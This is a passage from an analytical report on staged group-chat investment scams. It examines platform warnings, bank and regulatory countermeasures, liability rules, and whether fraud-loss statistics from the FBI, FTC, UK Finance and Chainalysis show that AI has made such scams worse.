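WhatsApp can warn people about a group without reading its encrypted messages. Since August 2025, it has shown a "safety overview" when someone outside a user's contacts adds them to a group they may not recognise, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). The overview shows who sent the invitation, when the group began and how many members it has (The Week, *Avoiding WhatsApp scams*, 2025), and whether any of the user's contacts are members (The Express Tribune, *WhatsApp introduces features to spot scams*). The user can leave without opening the chat, and WhatsApp mutes the group until they choose to stay.

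Telegram lets users restrict who can add them to groups. It also shows users details about a stranger who messages them for the first time, such as when the stranger joined Telegram and the country of their phone number.

Neither company appears to have published evidence that these measures prevent losses. WhatsApp could test its screen by withholding it from a random sample of users for a few weeks and comparing how many people in each group later reported a scam.

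Learning that a group of 90 investors began last week and contains nobody they know should make a user suspicious, although the number of members might reassure some people. An operator can avoid the first warning sign by letting the group age before inviting targets. The bigger weakness is that many targets join by choice after seeing an ad or following a link, as in the Morocoin case, so a warning designed for people added by a stranger may never appear.

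If a chat with a new contact shows signs of a common scam, Messenger offers an AI review of recent messages if the user agrees to share them. This could work well for a target who has doubts, but someone who already trusts the professor has little reason to accept.

### Checking the trading app

Google and Apple can reject a fake trading platform's app when its developer submits it, but that review may not reveal much. The fraudsters behind OPCOPRO, for example, could change what their app displayed after the stores had approved it.

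Reviewers could ask financial regulators whether the developer is licensed to offer trading. They would have to check what any licence covers, since several of the companies in the SEC's cases presented routine registrations as proof of legitimacy. An operator whose app fails the review can still send targets to a website, so app stores can make the fraud less convincing but can't prevent it.

### Stopping a payment the customer wants to make

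Banks have become good at noticing when a thief uses someone else's account. A staged group avoids these checks because the real customer logs in from their usual phone and approves the payment. PYMNTS's *Scams Move From the Inbox to the Text Screen* (2026) points out that the bank can examine the transaction but can't see the messages that persuaded the customer to make it.

In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick a bank customer into sending them money. British losses from it rose by 22 percent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2 percent to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

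A bank can ask what the payment is for, but the target may sincerely answer that it is an investment they have followed for months. The group's leaders can also prepare the target for the question, for example by saying that banks dislike competition from crypto. In the 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues, about half of the people whom a bank, shop or other organisation tried to stop still lost money.

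British law has allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual since October 2024. The delay gives the bank time to call the customer and the customer time to talk to someone else. That should help most when a fraud depends on urgency, and less when a group has spent four months building trust and can easily wait three more days.

Singapore's police can intervene more forcefully. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, they can order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. The person can still get money for living expenses. The power is meant for people whom neither the police nor family members have been able to convince that they are being scammed, so it can protect people who ignore a bank's warning.

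Such an order overrides an adult's decision about their own money, and a mistake could block a legitimate investment. It also works only if somebody alerts the police in time. A target who has stopped discussing money with relatives may have nobody to alert them, and an order to a bank cannot freeze crypto that the target has already bought. The number of orders would not show how much money the law had saved, because some people would have changed their minds without an order and others will pay once it ends.

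Victims who act quickly after a payment may sometimes recover their money. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher for victims who go to their bank than for those who report elsewhere. The gap probably overstates the benefit of going to a bank, because people who paid by card or bank transfer have more reason to do so than people who paid in crypto, and their payments are easier to reverse.

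### How liability changes who pays for prevention

How hard a bank tries to stop these payments depends partly on who bears the loss. Suppose 100 of every million payments go to fraudsters, and a bank's software flags 80 of them along with 1 percent of honest payments. The bank then has to call about 10,080 customers, which costs around £50,000 at £5 a call. If the calls persuade half of the 80 victims not to pay, and each would have lost £5,000, they prevent £200,000 in losses.

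| Who bears the loss | Cost of calls to the customer's bank | Losses that bank avoids | Net result for that bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | £50,000 | £0 | −£50,000 |
| The customer's bank and the recipient's bank, equally | £50,000 | £100,000 | +£50,000 |
| The customer's bank | £50,000 | £200,000 | +£150,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a bank might neglect a measure that saves customers far more than it costs. Britain has used the arrangement in the middle row since 7 October 2024. Banks must reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

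Charging the recipient's bank gives it a reason to look for mule accounts, which are a bottleneck for scammers whatever AI they use. If scarcer accounts raised laundering costs from 30 to 40 percent of the stolen money, the break-even rate with AI in the worked example would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 percent.

The rule gives victims of staged groups limited protection. The average Morocoin investor lost more than the maximum reimbursement. The rule also covers only transfers between British accounts, and only when someone else controls the receiving account. A target who sends money to their own account at a crypto exchange, buys crypto and transfers it to a fake platform may therefore get nothing back.

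The reimbursement rule was already in force in both of the periods compared, so the 22 percent rise in losses doesn't show that it failed. The rule can also succeed without reducing total losses, since reimbursement helps victims even when the fraudsters keep the money. Some critics of such rules expect customers to take less care if they know they will get a refund. This seems less likely in a staged group, where people pay because they believe their profits are real.

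Under the British rule, the platforms where the fraud began pay nothing. Two-thirds of authorised push payment scams start on technology platforms, according to the annual report of UK Finance, the banks' trade association (covered in Computer Weekly, *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*, 2026). UK Finance wants stronger obligations on technology and telecoms companies, which would shift some of the cost away from its members. Its argument is still reasonable, because a platform can remove an ad before it reaches thousands of people, whereas a bank has to persuade each victim separately.

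Documents obtained by Reuters suggest that Meta responds to the size of the penalty. Its staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, well below the $7 billion a year that the riskiest ads brought in. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, and staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than Meta's entire profit there. Meta quickly began verifying advertisers. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denies that the company acts only when regulators force it to.

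Another internal analysis estimated that making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. Liability on that scale would raise H, the cost of leaving a scammer in place, and so lower the probability at which a ban makes financial sense. If H rose to equal B, Meta would ban anyone more likely than not to be a scammer. That would remove many more scammers, but up to half of the advertisers banned near the new threshold would be honest.

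## Whether loss figures show an effect of AI

National loss figures reflect both how cheaply fraudsters can operate and how well banks and platforms stop them. If AI has made groups of fake personas much cheaper to run, fraud operations should be contacting more targets, working in more languages, taking more small sums, and each finding more victims.

Many small losses would barely change the loss totals. Suppose 10,000 more Americans a year lost $500 each to AI-run groups, and all of them complained to the FBI. The FBI's count of investment complaints would rise by 14 percent, but the reported losses would rise by less than 0.1 percent.

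### Investment fraud in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FTC keeps a separate American database, which it described to Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Britain has a count from banks, through UK Finance, in Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud* (2026), and a count from the police in Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. The Australian total is from Capital Brief's *Australians reported nearly $2.2b in scam losses in 2025*.

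| Source | Investment fraud losses, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Reports or cases | Change from 2024 | Loss per report or case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $8.65 billion | +32% | 72,984 | +52% | $118,500 (mean) |
| FTC | Over $7.9 billion | +39% | – | – | Over $10,000 (probably median) |
| UK Finance | £221.5 million | +40% | 14,893 | +26% | £14,900 (mean) |
| British police | About £880 million | – | 34,673 | +31% | £25,300 (mean) |
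| Australia | A$837.7 million | −11% | – | – | – |

The $10,000 that the FTC calls an "average individual loss" seems to be a median rather than a mean. A mean that low would require nearly 800,000 victims, but only about a million people reported losing money to any kind of fraud in 2024. The figure is also close to the 2024 median, which SC Media puts at more than $9,000.

The two American sources overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. Their totals therefore can't be added together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The British sources count different things. The banks count defrauded cards or accounts rather than people (UK Finance, 2026), and their total presumably misses much of the money that victims send through foreign accounts.

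None of these totals counts staged groups separately. The closest is the FBI's category of "investment club scams", which produced about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses in 2025, or $100,000 per complaint. These were only 2 percent of investment complaints. But the FBI also says that victims of crypto investment fraud, who lost $7.2 billion, often join groups of supposed industry insiders, so that much larger category probably includes many staged groups.

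### Losses before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so 2023 was the first full year in which fraudsters could easily use it. The table covers wider categories of fraud, which have longer records. The British row covers authorised push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves.

| Reported losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
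| All complaints to the FBI ($ billion) | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 20.9 |
| Frauds that began on social media, FTC ($ billion) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Authorised push payment fraud, Britain (£ million) | – | 583 | 485 | 460 | 484 | 576 |
| All scams, Australia (A$ billion) | – | – | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

American losses grew fastest before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, and by 21 to 33 percent a year since. Losses reported to the FTC from scams that began on social media tripled in 2021. Their recorded growth in 2025 was 11 percent, which is too low because the FTC stopped collecting reports for about six weeks during that autumn's government shutdown. If losses in those weeks were like the rest of the year, the growth was about 25 percent, much the same as in 2023 and 2024.

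Percentage growth usually slows as a total gets bigger, so the slowdown isn't evidence that AI had no effect. But it does make the increase in American losses poor evidence of an AI effect, since losses were already rising steeply.

In other countries, losses fell while scammers were adopting AI. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reports that British losses to authorised push payment fraud fell by 5 percent in 2023. In 2025 they were still just below the 2021 peak of £583.2 million given in City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. But British investment fraud reached a record in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026).

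Australian losses rose 7.8 percent in 2025 but were still 29.7 percent below their 2022 peak, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Investment losses, which were A$945 million in 2024 according to AFIA's industry summary *NASC*, fell again in 2025. In Singapore, scams and cybercrime together fell by almost a quarter in 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) credits new measures, including requirements for online platforms to disrupt criminal activity.

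Fraudsters can use the same models, in English, against both Australians and Americans. The opposite trends in the two countries' investment losses therefore suggest that something other than AI, such as local defences or which country fraudsters choose to target, has had a large effect. AI may still have kept Australian losses from falling further.

Early figures for 2026 also differ between countries. In Britain, losses to authorised push payment fraud rose 22 percent in the first half of the year, according to the Business Quarter article on UK payment fraud. In Australia, losses reported to the government's Scamwatch service fell 17 percent in the first quarter, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026). AAP's *Scammers fleece Aussies of almost $250m in three months* reports that the regulator was waiting to see whether the fall was the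 start of a trend.

### Whether victims are losing smaller sums

The FBI's latest investment fraud figures fit the prediction of more small losses fairly well. The mean loss rose from about $115,500 in 2023 to $137,100 in 2024, then fell to $118,500 in 2025 as the number of complaints jumped. Cheaper conversation could produce this fall if it made poorer targets worth pursuing. However, the fall covers only one year and returned the mean to roughly its 2023 level.

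Figures for all frauds reported to the FTC in 2024 also fit. The number of reports was stable, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent, according to the FTC (2025). Total losses rose by 25 percent, so the mean loss per victim must have fallen by about 11 percent. Fraudsters may have become more persuasive, or people who lost nothing may have become less likely to report.

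Other evidence points the opposite way. The FTC attributes most of the growth in losses since 2020 to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more. The mean loss per British investment fraud case rose by about 11 percent in 2025. Chainalysis estimates, according to Investment Executive, that the average loss in crypto scams rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. AI could also contribute to larger losses by making personas more convincing, so almost any change in the average loss could be explained as an effect of AI.

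### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. Of these, 4,356 were investment complaints, with losses of $632 million. They made up 6 percent of all investment complaints and 7 percent of investment losses.

A complaint gets the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Mentioning the "AI-generated signals" of the Morocoin clubs would therefore qualify a victim's complaint, even if people had written every message in the chat. If a group of 90 software-run personas defrauded someone, the complaint would not get the label unless the victim suspected that software was involved, and targets can rarely know whether a fellow member is software.

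Romance fraud hints at how much the label misses. Scam-compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day, largely to befriend targets, yet only 2.7 percent of the FBI's romance fraud complaints mention AI. The rate is higher for investment fraud, perhaps partly because fraudsters often sell AI as the investment. The comparison is rough because some romance-baiting cases are probably filed under investment fraud.

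The FBI notes that total investment losses were far larger than the AI-related ones and says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap would be just as large, though, if most of these frauds used no AI. The FBI's claim is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from other sources, such as interviews with workers. The AI-related label also can't show a trend yet, because the FBI's three-year comparison leaves it out.

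Fraud that begins online does not necessarily involve AI, since scammers can post advertisements and send messages without it. The newspaper City AM nonetheless describes the two-thirds of British authorised push payment cases that began online as "reflecting scammers using AI".

### The Chainalysis comparison

Chainalysis traces payments on blockchains, the public records of crypto transactions. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee, includes the company's comparison of scams that had paid sellers of AI tools with scams that had no visible payments to such sellers.

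| | Linked to AI sellers | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The difference is large, but the tools may not have caused it. A big operation has more money to spend on tools, more staff to use them and more reason to try them. It also makes more purchases of every kind, so Chainalysis has more chances to spot a payment to an AI seller.

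An invented example shows how much this alone could explain. Suppose AI tools have no effect on revenue, and that 900 small operations earn $500,000 each and 100 large ones earn $5 million each. If 36 of the small operations and 54 of the large ones buy AI tools, the buyers earn an average of $3.2 million and the others about $727,000, which is almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found.

The testimony contains another reason to suspect that size is responsible. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times "more effective in dollar terms", and those that bought phishing kits were 688 times more effective. Operations that buy accounts in bulk are mostly large already, so the first figure doesn't mean that a small fraudster could multiply their income by 238 by buying a batch of accounts.

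Burns Koven takes the higher number of transfers as evidence that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and the higher revenue as evidence that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. But daily revenue and daily transfers were both about nine times higher, which suggests that the typical transfer was about the same size. This is only a rough check, because one figure is a median and the other an average, but it fits scammers reaching more victims better than it fits them persuading each victim to pay more.

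The comparison is also weak evidence about language models in particular, because the sellers offered face-swapping and deepfake software too. A scammer who paid for ChatGPT with a bank card would fall in the group with no visible link, so both groups probably contain many AI users. That would make any benefit of AI look smaller than it is, while the effect of size makes it look bigger.

### What else changed at the same time

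Scam compounds grew into a large industry during the same years, and thousands of extra workers can raise losses without any AI. Chainalysis found that from about 2022, payments to pig-butchering scams dropped notably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday. Software can run through a holiday, so these scams evidently still depended on people for some of the work, although those people may have been handling payments rather than chatting with victims. Raids lower losses, but their effect may not last. According to Burns Koven, sellers on the marketplace Huione Guarantee carried on elsewhere with little interruption after it was disrupted.

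Rising cryptocurrency prices increase fraud losses by attracting inexperienced investors and making fake profits easier to believe. But prices can't explain the whole trend, since American losses rose by half in 2022, when bitcoin lost more than 60 percent of its value.

Meta also cut scam ads and other banned content from Chinese advertisers in late 2024, then let much of it return by mid-2025. That return could have raised losses in 2025 regardless of the tools fraudsters used. New rules on reimbursement and delayed payments also changed British banks' practices from October 2024.

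A change in reporting habits alone could have a large effect on reported losses. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6 percent, reported losses would rise by about 25 percent even if fraud stayed the same. In the FBI's figures for 2025, harassment complaints rose by 85 percent and threats of violence more than tripled, so part of the jump in investment complaints may come from changes in what people report or how the FBI classifies complaints.

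Victims often report late as well. The FBI warned 3,780 people in 2025 that they were caught in a crypto investment fraud, and 78 percent of them had not known. British police say many victims discovered the fraud only when they reviewed their investments, so some of the losses reported in one year come from frauds the year before.

Changes in counting methods can also make figures from different years hard to compare. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reports that authorised push payment cases fell by 20 percent in 2024, which implies about 186,000 cases that year. UK Finance reported a 7 percent increase for 2025, which implies about 232,000 cases in 2024. Chainalysis revises its estimates even more. It first put all illicit crypto activity in 2023 at $24.2 billion, and a year later at $46.1 billion, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

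### Data that could separate the causes

The FBI and its counterparts could ask on complaint forms whether the victim joined a group chat, how many members it had, and whether any of them also messaged the victim privately. They could then count staged groups separately and track the losses they cause over time. The answers wouldn't show who wrote the messages, but investigators could check a sample against seized phones and AI companies' records.

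Comparing losses across languages would be a better test. Fraudsters could always find English speakers, but probably few compounds had many workers who wrote good Finnish or Hungarian. If losses among speakers of such languages grew by 60 percent after models learned to write them well, while losses among English speakers grew by 20 percent, translation would be a likely cause of the difference. Researchers would need to study several languages that models learned to write well at different times, because one country's losses can change for many local reasons.

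Chainalysis could compare each operation's revenue before and after its first purchase from an AI seller, then compare that change with the change at operations of similar size that bought nothing from AI sellers. An operation might buy tools because it was already expanding, so the comparison should include its growth before the purchase. The company could also publish the size of the Chinese New Year drop for each year, which should shrink if software is taking over the work.

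Records from raided compounds would be the most direct evidence. They could show how many targets each worker handled, how many of those targets paid, and how much each conversation cost, before and after the compound adopted AI. Researchers could then calculate the break-even rate from data instead of inventing one.
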